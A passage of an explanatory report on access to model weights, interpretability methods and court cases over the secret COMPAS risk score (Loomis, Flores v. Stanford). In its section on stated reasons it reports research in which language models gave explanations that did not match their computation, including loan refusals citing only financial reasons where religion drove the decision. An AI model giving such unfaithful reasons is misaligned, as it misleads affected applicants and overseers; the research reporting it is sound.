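# Trade secrecy, access to model weights and who can explain the decisions of deployed AI models

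## What a mechanistic explanation needs and who holds it

A mechanistic explanation of an AI model's decision identifies which computations inside the model caused the output and includes tests that measure or change those computations. Making one requires the numbers inside the model. For most commercial models, only the developer has these numbers, and developers generally treat them as trade secrets. Judges, legislators and researchers have therefore had to decide who may look inside a model and on what terms, and to ask whether looking inside would explain the decision.

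Suppose a lender refuses someone a loan using a language model it rents from a technology company. The lender sends each application to the company's servers with some instructions of its own, and receives a decision and a paragraph of reasons. The technology company is the *provider*, the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market (also called the "developer" or, in court cases, the "vendor"). The lender is the *deployer*, the company or public body that uses the model to make or support decisions. If the applicant receives a letter of refusal and asks for reasons, the question goes to the lender, which often has a legal duty to answer but can see little more of the model's workings than the applicant can. The provider could examine the model, but it has never dealt with the applicant.

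### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with some non-linear steps. The *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model does this. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a Columbia meeting on open AI, describes them as the numerical values of all a model's parameters. *Activations* are the intermediate values the model computes while it processes a particular input. The weights are the same for every applicant, but the activations differ from one application to the next and are lost when the run ends unless someone saves them. A *gradient* is the rate at which the output would change if one of the numbers inside the model changed slightly.

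A model small enough to work by hand makes this concrete. Let it take four inputs: income *I* and debt *D*, both in tens of thousands of dollars, the number of late payments *L*, and a flag *P* that equals 1 for certain postcodes and 0 for all others. It computes two internal values and then a score:

- unit 1 = I − D − P
- unit 2 = L + 3P
- score = (2 × unit 1) − unit 2

The lender approves any application that scores above zero. The refused applicant has an income of 5, a debt of 3, one late payment and a flagged postcode, so unit 1 is 1, unit 2 is 4, and the score is −2. The multipliers in the three formulas are weights, and the values 1 and 4 are activations. The gradient of the score is 2 with respect to unit 1 and −1 with respect to unit 2.

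A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next word, and researchers often track the difference between two logits. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" as its example. For the lender, the difference would be "approve" minus "refuse".

### Four methods of looking inside

**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the model's activations, without changing them. In the toy model, if no applicant has more than two late payments, the rule "unit 2 is at least 3" identifies the flagged postcodes without error. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a use for a probe that fails. If no classifier can tell from the internals whether a user has identified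 as conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the model will not pander to the user's politics than many sample conversations would be. A successful probe proves less, because it shows that information is present in the model but not that the decision depends on it. If the weight on unit 2 in the last formula were set to zero, the probe would work exactly as well, although unit 2 could no longer affect the decision.

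To find out what a decision depends on, a researcher has to change part of the model's computation and measure the effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes one way to do this, called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one input and saves its activations. They then run it on a second input that differs in one respect, replace a chosen activation with the saved value, and measure how much the output changes. They repeat this for every component of interest. For the refused applicant, the natural comparison is the same application with a different postcode.

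| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused application (P = 1) | 1 | 4 | −2 | Refuse |
| Same application, unflagged postcode (P = 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 | Approve |
| Refused application, unit 1 copied from the approved run | 2 | 4 | 0 | Refuse |
| Refused application, unit 2 copied from the approved run | 1 | 1 | 1 | Approve |

The postcode lowers this applicant's score by 5 points. Unit 1 carries 2 of these points and unit 2 carries 3, and only the patch to unit 2 reverses the decision. Multiplying each gradient by the change in its unit gives the same 2 and 3 without any patching. This shortcut is only approximate in a real network, where not all steps are linear, and researchers use it as a fast first screen. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) writes the patch as *do*(a = a′), in the causal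 notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The notation indicates that the experimenter sets the value rather than observing it with a probe.

Copying an activation from the approved run into the refused one tests whether it is sufficient to restore approval, while copying the other way tests whether the original value was necessary to keep approval. In the toy model, unit 2 passes both tests and unit 1 fails both, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests often give different results. When either of two components is enough to produce the result, disabling one of them changes nothing, and an experimenter who only disabled them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Real networks contain such backups, and in one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Patching also can't show how a model uses anything the two inputs share,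 so the experiment above doesn't show how the model treats income.

Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan (2024), working at the American lender Discover, tried this in *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*. They gave GPT-2, a small language model, prompts about possible breaches of fair-lending law. They traced its answers largely to five attention heads (components that move information between words), three of which pushed towards the answer and two against it. They could do this because GPT-2's weights are public. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than anything a lender would rent today, and its task was to spot violations in text, which is quite different from deciding on loans.

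**Sparse autoencoders.** Unit 2 in the toy model mixes two unrelated things, late payments and postcodes. Neurons in language models very often mix concepts in this way. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the usual explanation in *Circuit Tracing*, that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on activations from a large number of inputs. It learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few active "features" from a very large stock, and many of these features match a concept that a person can name. Ideally it would split the 4 in unit 2 into 3 for the postcode and 1 for the late payment. Like a probe, it reads activations without changing the model. It gives researchers a vocabulary for describing the model's internal state, but to learn whether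 a feature matters to an output, they must still suppress or boost it and check whether the output changes.

**Attribution graphs.** An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps from one input to one output, with features as its nodes. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI developer Anthropic, train a stand-in, made of features, for parts of the network. They then freeze the attention pattern for the prompt and run gradients backwards from the output. Each arrow's value is the activation at its source multiplied by the weight of the link. For the refused applicant, the two arrows into the score would be 1 × 2 = 2 and 4 × (−1) = −4, which add up to −2.

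The method uses weights, activations and gradients, and its stand-in is an imperfect copy of the original model. For a small 18-layer test model, the best stand-in chose the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts. Corrections for each prompt make the outputs match, but the stand-in may still reach its output by a different route. A graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test by intervening on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas on the path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model's answer changed to Sacramento.

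Later work has extended the method to longer inputs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a test with a 12-paragraph set of instructions and eight questions, each of which depended on a particular paragraph. The share of attribution going to the right paragraph rose for every question. The instructions were artificial, but a lender's instructions to a rented model have much the same form, and a tool of this kind might identify which instruction led to a refusal. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a method that needs only a single run of the model, with no stand-in or patching, but still has to read the model's internals during that run.

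### Levels of access

The access a provider grants limits what a person can do with these methods. Casper and colleagues sort access into levels, and the level each method requires depends on what it reads and changes.

| Access | What it allows | Probes | Activation patching | Sparse autoencoders | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs and seeing outputs | No | No | No | No |
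| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal values, such as output probabilities or selected activations | Only with activations | No, if the values are read-only | Only with activations in bulk | No |
| De facto white-box | Running any process on the model through an interface, without copying the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White-box | Weights, architecture and all activations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
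| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | No | No | No | No |

The grey-box row is debatable. Casper and colleagues rule out all mechanistic interpretability at that level, but their definition of grey-box access includes inner activations, which are all a probe needs. The row below matters more for disputes about secrecy because it separates studying a model from possessing a copy, the distinction behind proposals for "structured access". Outside-the-box access doesn't permit any of the four methods on its own, but someone who has it may be able to answer a question those methods leave open, such as why training gave the postcode any weight.

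Most outsiders have only the access described in the top row. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues write that they know of no closed model whose provider supplies its internal states, and they conclude that closed models cannot support mechanistic work. Providers often give even the specialists who test new models for dangerous capabilities only black-box access, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Tools exist for models with public weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a shared service for experiments on the internals of very large open models, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws attribution graphs for open models. Outsiders cannot use either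 on closed models such as Claude. An expert working for the refused applicant could therefore use the methods above on a public model but not on the model used to refuse the loan.

Michaelov and colleagues raise two further difficulties that would remain even if the provider agreed to give access to the weights. Providers update and retire models, sometimes without notice, so access to today's weights may not explain last year's refusal. Commercial products also usually combine the model with hidden instructions, filters and other software. If a filter produced the refusal, the model's activations won't explain it.

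In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors should get at least black-box access and that full access is often unnecessary. Their reasons are that query results come unambiguously from the system itself, expose no proprietary code, and stay comparable when the provider changes its methods. The toy model partly supports this, since resubmitting the application with another postcode turns the refusal into an approval and so shows that the postcode made the difference. That might be most of what a discrimination complaint needs, but it would not show how the postcode affected the decision. Cen and Alur also accept that black-box tests cannot establish a developer's intentions and may fall short of what a legal remedy requires.

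### Stated reasons and surrogate models

The lender has the model's written reasons, but a language model produces these in the same way as any other text, and nothing forces them to match the computation behind the decision. Lindsey and colleagues found a mismatch in simple arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku ran two processes in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, its answer described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating human descriptions in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

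Loan decisions show the same gap. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on synthetic applications, adding or removing one detail at a time. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the change flipped the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the refusal and as acceptable in the approval. The effect is modest, but an applicant refused because of it would have received only financial reasons. The researchers found all this with black-box access, which sometimes lets outsiders show that stated reasons leave out a cause but does not let them identify the mechanism that produced the decision.

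A *surrogate* is a simpler model that someone fits to the original's inputs and outputs in order to explain the original. Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives a perfect surrogate for the toy model, with a score of 2I − 2D − L − 5P. It matches the original on every possible application, but it is not a mechanistic explanation, because it leaves out units 1 and 2 and so can't reveal that 3 of the 5 points passed through unit 2. It is still a good guide to what the applicant would have to change. Surrogates for real networks are only approximate, and Casper and colleagues point to research in which such methods misidentified causes, or in which an adversary could rig them to give harmful decisions an innocent explanation. The stand-in behind an attribution graph is also a kind of surrogate, but researchers fit it to the model's internal values and then check its predictions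 by intervening on the original, and both steps require access.

### Secrecy and complexity

People call a model opaque for two different reasons, and the remedies differ. One reason is secrecy. The three formulas above are short, but if the provider refused to reveal them, the applicant could explain the decision no better than if it came from a network of a trillion weights. Disclosing the formulas would solve the problem within minutes.

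A model can remain too complex to explain even after its weights are disclosed. Anyone can download GPT-2, but Golgoon and colleagues recount that earlier researchers needed 26 attention heads to account for how its smallest version works out which of two people in a sentence is receiving a drink. Anthropic has every weight of Claude 3.5 Haiku, yet Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Methods have advanced since, but in 2026 Michaelov and colleagues still concluded that open weights are only "sometimes" enough for mechanistic work.

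Both causes apply to the most advanced models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and also need an expert to interpret them. A provider that claims secrecy may therefore be withholding information that would settle the dispute or information that nobody can yet interpret, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

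### Trade secrets, privilege and protective orders

A *trade secret* is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of a closed model fit this description well, since they cost a great deal to produce and a competitor with a copy could run the model at once. Even without a full copy, Charnock and colleagues note, an outsider can infer a model's size and architecture from output probabilities alone. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations might allow an outsider to reconstruct the weights themselves. These risks give providers a reason to refuse even grey-box access, though Casper and colleagues think that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the risk of a leak to a level that companies already tolerate from their own staff.

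If the applicant sues in the United States, the case will reach *discovery*, the stage when each side can make the other hand over relevant evidence. A demand to the lender may produce the application, the lender's instructions and the model's reply, but not the weights, which the lender has never had. The applicant needs an order that applies to the provider to get those, and the provider will answer that the weights are a trade secret.

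That answer can lead to two different results. A *trade-secret privilege* is a rule of evidence that lets the holder refuse, subject to conditions, to disclose the secret in court. If a court upholds it, the applicant's expert sees none of the secret material and the case goes ahead without the weights. Under a *protective order*, the holder discloses the secret, but only to named people, who may use it only for this case. An expert could then run the patching experiment on the real model, if the order covers a working model and its internal values as well as documents about them. The applicant may not be one of the named people, in which case the expert could know how the model arrived at the refusal but be unable to tell the applicant.

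## State v. Loomis: a sentencing score with secret weights

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided whether a judge may consider a risk score at sentencing when neither the judge nor the defendant knows how the score weighs its inputs. Commentators often describe the case as one in which a court refused to show a defendant a secret algorithm, but that was not the question the court answered. The score came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a questionnaire-based tool made by the company Northpointe. COMPAS is far simpler than a language model, so secrecy was the main obstacle to explaining a score.

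### The plea, the report and the sentence

Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to the two less serious charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement let the judge take them into account.

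The judge then ordered a presentence report, which corrections staff write to inform the sentence. It included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis's risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending generally and of reoffending violently, each on a scale from 1 to 10. All three scores were high. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. In ruling out probation, the judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". The two sentences added up to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

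Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, the psychologist David Thompson, testified that courts had very little information about how COMPAS calculates a score, and did not know whether it compared a defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and that the score had only corroborated the other findings.

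### What the court decided

Loomis argued that by using COMPAS, the court had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said it had sentenced him using information he could not check, judged him by statistics about groups, and taken his gender into account.

On the first point, Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court held that a judge had breached due process by imposing a death sentence based partly on a confidential report. In *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, his lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), compared a COMPAS score to a presentence report in which the defendant may read the final recommendation but none of the findings behind it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment, and Loomis could dispute the scores by pointing to other evidence. He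 could also check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with it, such as the entry listing 12 previous arrests.

Rosenberg also argued that COMPAS would probably not meet the standard for expert evidence at a trial, because nobody outside the company could test its method. The court did not address this, since the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. It held that a judge could still reach an individualized sentence using a score based on group statistics, by treating the score as one factor among several.

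The gender claim shows how secrecy affected the case. Loomis said that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The State said that COMPAS assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender. The formula would have shown which calculation Northpointe used, but the court ruled without finding out. It held that using gender was acceptable if it made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't proved the judge relied on his gender.

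The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence and set limits on future use. Judges may not use COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge that:

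- Northpointe has invoked secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores use group data and can't identify a particular person as high-risk.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
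- Northpointe designed COMPAS for decisions by corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Judges learn from the first warning that the weights are secret, but not how much to discount the score as a result. The court did not need to resolve that problem because it found that the trial judge had given COMPAS "little or no weight". Rosenberg had argued the opposite, citing the sentencing transcript, in which the judge named the risk tools as a reason for refusing probation.

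No justice dissented, but two wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it, because reliance would violate due process. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. At oral argument, the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused without comment. Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get."

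### What the court did not decide about disclosure

Rosenberg asked for a new sentencing hearing and argued that judges should not use COMPAS at sentencing at all. The brief did not ask the court to make Northpointe, which was not a party to the case, hand over its source code or weights. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's opinion mentions no such request and no claim of trade-secret privilege. The justices reported that Northpointe considered COMPAS a trade secret, but they did not decide whether the company was right or whether a court could make it show the formula to a defence expert under a protective order.

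The court held that a judge may consider a score even though its weights are secret. It did not refuse a request for source code on trade-secret grounds, so *Loomis* does not stop later defendants from asking for the weights. Defendants in DNA cases have asked for source code directly, and in *Flores v. Stanford* a court later ordered COMPAS models to be disclosed to an expert.

In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal, which left the Wisconsin decision in force. Declining to hear a case is not a ruling on the merits, so the decision did not become binding on any other state.

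### What was public and what was secret

Northpointe publishes the general form of its scores in a manual for corrections staff, the *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core*. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduce the formula for violent reoffending. In standard notation it is:

violence score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocation and education) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

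The guide prints the letter *w* in place of every weight and gives no values. The signs show that being older lowers the score and that the last three terms raise it. Northpointe calculates those three terms, called "subscales", from 9, 12 and 5 questionnaire items respectively. The score for general reoffending also combines the two ages with subscales, but these cover criminal involvement, substance abuse, and vocation and education. The software turns the raw result into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a reference population.

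| Part of the calculation | What outsiders could know | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Which items feed which subscale | — |
| Subscales | Their names | How the items combine |
| Raw score | Which terms raise it and which lower it | The weights, and any adjustment to age before weighting |
| Score from 1 to 10 | That it is a comparison with other people | The raw scores that mark each step |

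A full questionnaire has 137 items, and many critics have treated all of them as inputs to the risk score. The company, which now trades as equivant, rejects this. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* says most items measure a person's needs, such as treatment, and are not used to predict risk. By the count above, the violence score uses at most 26 items besides the two ages.

Experts disagreed about the inputs. Rosenberg reports that Thompson testified the bars for general and violent risk depended only on current age, age at first offence and criminal history. Northpointe's formula also has a term for vocation and education, which covers questions such as how hard a person finds it to get a job paying above the minimum wage. The 21 answers that the court said Loomis could check concerned his criminal record.

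### Whether checking the inputs and the score is enough

The court's reasoning can be tested on an invented score with two inputs, age and number of prior arrests. Suppose everyone knows that age lowers the score and that priors raise it, as in the published formula, but the weights are secret. Two of the many possible rules are:

- Rule A: score = 5 − (0.1 × age) + (1.0 × priors)
- Rule B: score = 10 − (0.25 × age) + (0.5 × priors)

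| Person | Score under rule A | Score under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20, four priors | 7 | 7 |
| Aged 40, four priors | 5 | 2 |
| Aged 20, two priors | 5 | 6 |

A 20-year-old with four priors scores 7 under both rules. He can confirm his age, record and score, but not tell whether being 20 rather than 40 added two points or five. His lawyer may want to argue that youth is a reason for leniency and has already raised his score, but can't say by how much.

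Suppose the file is wrong and he has only two priors. He can find and prove the mistake, as the court expected defendants to do, but without the weights he can't show that it mattered. If a score of 6 or more counts as high-risk, the mistake moved him into the high-risk group under rule A, where his correct score is 5. Under rule B his correct score is 6, so he would have been in that group anyway.

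The preprint *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) recounts the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole and afterwards noticed an error on his COMPAS form. He could identify the wrong answer but could not show that it had affected his score, and the decision stood.

Secret weights also make it hard for a judge to combine a score with other evidence. The judge in *Loomis* cited the defendant's history and then treated COMPAS as corroboration. Under rule A, four priors add four points, so a high score largely repeats what the judge already knows from the record. Under rule B, they add only two. A judge who doesn't know which rule applies can't tell how much of the score is new information and may count the same arrests twice. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) also note in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal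 Justice Risk Scoring* that a judge who wants to give credit for something the score leaves out, such as a new drug treatment programme, doesn't know how many points it should be worth.

The court's view has some merit. Wrong inputs are a real danger. If 1% of answers are wrong, a form with 137 answers will contain more than one error on average. Researchers can also test how well COMPAS predicts across a population without knowing the weights, by comparing scores with later arrests. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin cited several such studies. A New York study found the accuracy satisfactory. A 2010 California study found that the general score met the usual standard but the violence score did not. Loomis could use such evidence to attack COMPAS in general, but not to find out why it had rated him as high-risk.

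Each rule above has three unknown numbers, a constant and two weights, but one person's inputs and score give only one equation, so infinitely many rules fit. Someone who had all three rows of the table and knew that the rule was linear could work out all three numbers. Under rule A, 20 extra years of age lower the score by 2, so each year lowers it by 0.1. Two fewer priors also lower the score by 2, so each prior adds 1. With black-box access, Loomis's expert could have obtained those rows by resubmitting the form with changed inputs, such as a different age, but Loomis had only his own result. Anyone with results from thousands of people could try to recover the formula, and several groups of researchers have tried.

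### Reconstructing COMPAS from outside

The news organisation ProPublica had published COMPAS scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida. Rudin and colleagues at Duke University added probation records from the county clerk and tried to recover the part of the COMPAS formula that depends on age.

To do this, they plotted each person's raw score against age and looked at the lowest scores. For someone arrested for the first time, age and age at first arrest are the same number, and the criminal-history terms should be at their minimum. If, for most ages, at least one such person also gave the lowest-risk answers to all the other questions, the lowest scores at those ages show the effect of age alone. Under the published formula, those scores should fall on a straight line.

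The minimum violence score fell with age, steeply at first and then more slowly. Each extra year lowered it by about 0.205 points up to the age of 22, 0.070 from then until about 35, 0.040 until about 48, and 0.026 after that. On these figures, a 20-year-old with no record starts roughly 1.5 raw points above a 40-year-old with no record. The curve for general reoffending also flattened with age, though less sharply. The method can't separate the effect of current age from that of age at first arrest when the two are equal.

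The rest of the formula was much harder to recover. After subtracting the age curve, Rudin and colleagues found that criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained. COMPAS may give criminal history little weight, but it's also possible that their records were flawed, that they assumed the wrong kind of formula, or that the county calculated scores inconsistently. They had no data on the 12 items about vocation and education or the 10 on substance abuse. They also found people with long records and very low scores, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible score for violence. If the published signs of the weights are right, a record like that can only raise a score. A missing or mistyped input therefore seems likely, but only someone with the formula and the original form could confirm it.

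The study also challenged ProPublica's claim that Black defendants received higher scores even after allowing for differences in criminal history, age and sex. ProPublica's analysis sorted ages into three broad bands. Rudin and colleagues argued that these bands poorly captured how scores vary with age, especially among the young, and that Black defendants in the data were younger on average. After they removed the effect of age, adding race to their models barely improved the predictions. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, beyond what age and criminal history explain. This conclusion about the formula doesn't alter ProPublica's separate finding, which the Wisconsin court cited, that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk more often than white ones.

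The age curve is persuasive because it is smooth and has fewer than ten outliers for each score. The conclusions about criminal history and race are weaker because they depend on what is left over after a partial reconstruction with many inputs missing. The researchers call their account of the formula a conjecture that only the designers of COMPAS could verify.

### Northpointe's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the company in 2020. Rudin and colleagues quote them as saying that the guide gives a "clearly informal description" of the violence score for practitioners, and that transformations of the variables are beyond its scope. Their reply comes close to conceding the main finding, because if the software transforms age before weighting it, the lowest scores would follow a curve and the printed formula would be incomplete. Rudin and colleagues answered that the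 guide prints an equation and that readers can reasonably take it as one.

In *Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin cited the 2015 edition of the same guide to explain what goes into a risk score. The justices had refused Northpointe's brief, so they took their understanding of COMPAS partly from a guide that the company later said was not a technical document.

Another of the company's corrections showed that a single fact known inside the company can change the results of an outside reconstruction. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between criminal history and the general score, which weakened one of their more surprising results.

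Jackson and Mendoza also said that every agency using COMPAS "already has full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes". If that includes the weights, Wisconsin's Department of Corrections could have explained Loomis's scores. That is hard to reconcile with the 2016 hearing, where the State's own lawyer could tell the justices little about how COMPAS worked. Rudin and colleagues also note that "agency" does not include the person whose score is in dispute.

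According to the same exchange, Northpointe described COMPAS as logistic regression with a few transformed inputs and was trying to make the model public under a patent. Logistic regression is a standard method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Such a formula is simple enough that an expert with the weights, the subscale rules and a copy of the form could recalculate a score by hand and show how much each answer contributed to it.

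### How Michigan's court treated the ruling

Michigan also attaches COMPAS assessments to presentence reports. In *People of Michigan v. Jose Humberto Canedo* (2021), the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear a defendant's appeal on the issue, saying only that it was not persuaded to review the questions he raised. Justice Megan Cavanagh agreed with the result because the defendant had not fully raised the issues, but she wrote separately about her concerns.

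Cavanagh described *Loomis* as limiting the use of COMPAS and requiring written warnings, and did not treat it as a ruling on access to the formula. She drew on the Wisconsin opinion for evidence against the tool, including ProPublica's findings and the need for regular updating. In Michigan, as in Wisconsin, a defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information and to a reasonable chance to challenge the report's contents. Cavanagh wrote that she did not see how anyone could challenge a prediction "without knowing how it was formulated". The Wisconsin justices had thought it enough that Loomis could check his answers and argue against the result. Cavanagh's opinion doesn't bind other courts, and the Michigan Supreme Court left the question open.

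## Flores v. Stanford: a court gives an expert the COMPAS models

In *Flores v. Stanford*, a group of prisoners asked for the numbers inside COMPAS, and a federal court in New York ordered Northpointe to produce them. Loomis had never requested these numbers. A dispute followed over who could read them, because the prisoners' expert was Cynthia Rudin, the Duke professor who had tried to reconstruct the formula without access to it.

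### Parole and the weight of youth

Carlos Flores was 17 in 1981 when he helped to rob a bar and an accomplice shot an off-duty police officer dead. His sentence was 21 years to life. The New York State Board of Parole turned him down ten times. He and another prisoner sued the board's members, and three months later, in June 2018, the board released him after 37 years in prison. The law firm Cravath took the case with Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor at Yale, and another lawyer, Avery Gilbert. The lawyers wanted to represent everyone serving a potential life sentence in New York for a crime committed before the age of 18. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022) puts their number at about 630.

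The US Supreme Court has held that almost all such offenders must have a "meaningful opportunity" to win release by showing maturity and rehabilitation. The trial judge, Briccetti (2019), ruled in *Opinion and Order* that this right extends to parole hearings. He let the prisoners pursue their claims of cruel and unusual punishment and denial of due process, but they could seek only a declaration of their rights, not an injunction. For that ruling, he assumed their allegations were true, as judges do at that stage.

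COMPAS is part of the case because state regulations require the Board to be guided by risk scores and to give an individualized reason whenever it departs from them to deny parole. The scores may carry more weight than the regulations suggest. According to the complaint, only one commissioner on each panel receives a prisoner's full file. The others, who have an equal vote, receive a short packet of four items, including the COMPAS report.

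The prisoners alleged that COMPAS sometimes counted their youth against them. Someone who enters prison at 15 has probably never married or held a job, and according to the complaint, COMPAS treats both facts, and an early first offence, as signs of higher risk. L'Mani Delima had killed a man at 13. At 26 he had a high score for felony violence, and the Board had refused him parole three times.

The violence formula in Northpointe's guide subtracts points for current age and for age at first arrest, so it was already public that youth raises a score. A prisoner gets older, but his age at first arrest never changes. If New York's scales follow the published formula, a man first arrested at 13 carries the extra points for life, and calculating how many requires the secret weight. Rudin and colleagues could not supply that number, because their age curve came from people whose current age was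 the same as their age at first arrest.

### The order to produce the models

Northpointe was not a party to the case. It had already handed over documents confirming that COMPAS uses age, but they did not show how much age counts. On 12 February 2021 the court ordered the company to produce two more things, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion & Order* of that September describes:

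- the regression models for the general and violent recidivism scales, which turn facts about a person into a prediction of new offences
- the "norm group" data, a store of offender records from several jurisdictions, which Northpointe used to build the models and to convert their results into the scores that commissioners see

To protect the company, the court limited the material to "attorney's and expert's eyes only". Under the protective order, eight named lawyers from the two sides could read it, but they could not file it publicly, use it outside the case, or discuss it with their clients. The clients on one side were the parole commissioners, so the order kept the material from the deployer as well as the prisoners. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Northpointe's Jackson and Mendoza, a year earlier, that every agency using COMPAS already had full access to its logic.

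No expert could see the models without Northpointe's written consent, unless the court overruled its objection. The company refused to consent to Rudin.

### Weighing the secret against the expert

Northpointe wrote that giving Rudin its "most proprietary information" would threaten its "very existence". It had some reason to be worried, because she had published papers against COMPAS and had said in a talk that "there should not be a business model" for it.

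Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy treated Northpointe's objection as a request under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a court forbid or control the disclosure of a trade secret for good cause. Federal law gives trade secrets no absolute privilege, and a company that wants protection ordinarily has to show that disclosure would cause it a specific and serious injury. McCarthy did not have to decide whether the models were trade secrets, because the prisoners' lawyers had not disputed it in writing. They tried to do so at the hearing, pointing out that Northpointe had already published the models' inputs, but she ruled that they had raised the argument too late.

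McCarthy first considered whether the formula was relevant. Northpointe argued that it hardly mattered, because every named plaintiff except Delima had favourable scores when the Board refused him parole. The company also wanted the court to decide first whether the case could proceed as a class action. McCarthy answered that the claim concerned how COMPAS treats young offenders in general, so it did not depend on each plaintiff having a high score. She saw no reason to wait, since the case was already more than three years old. But she rejected the prisoners' argument that they needed the models to question the commissioners, because the commissioners had said they had no idea how COMPAS worked.

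McCarthy next considered whether Rudin took part in competitive decisions. Courts worry about experts who also advise a rival, because they can't forget what they have read when they give that advice. Rudin swore that she had never worked for a competitor and had no plans to. Northpointe argued that she was as much of a threat as any direct competitor, but McCarthy replied that an outside advocate has no control over which algorithm a competitor uses.

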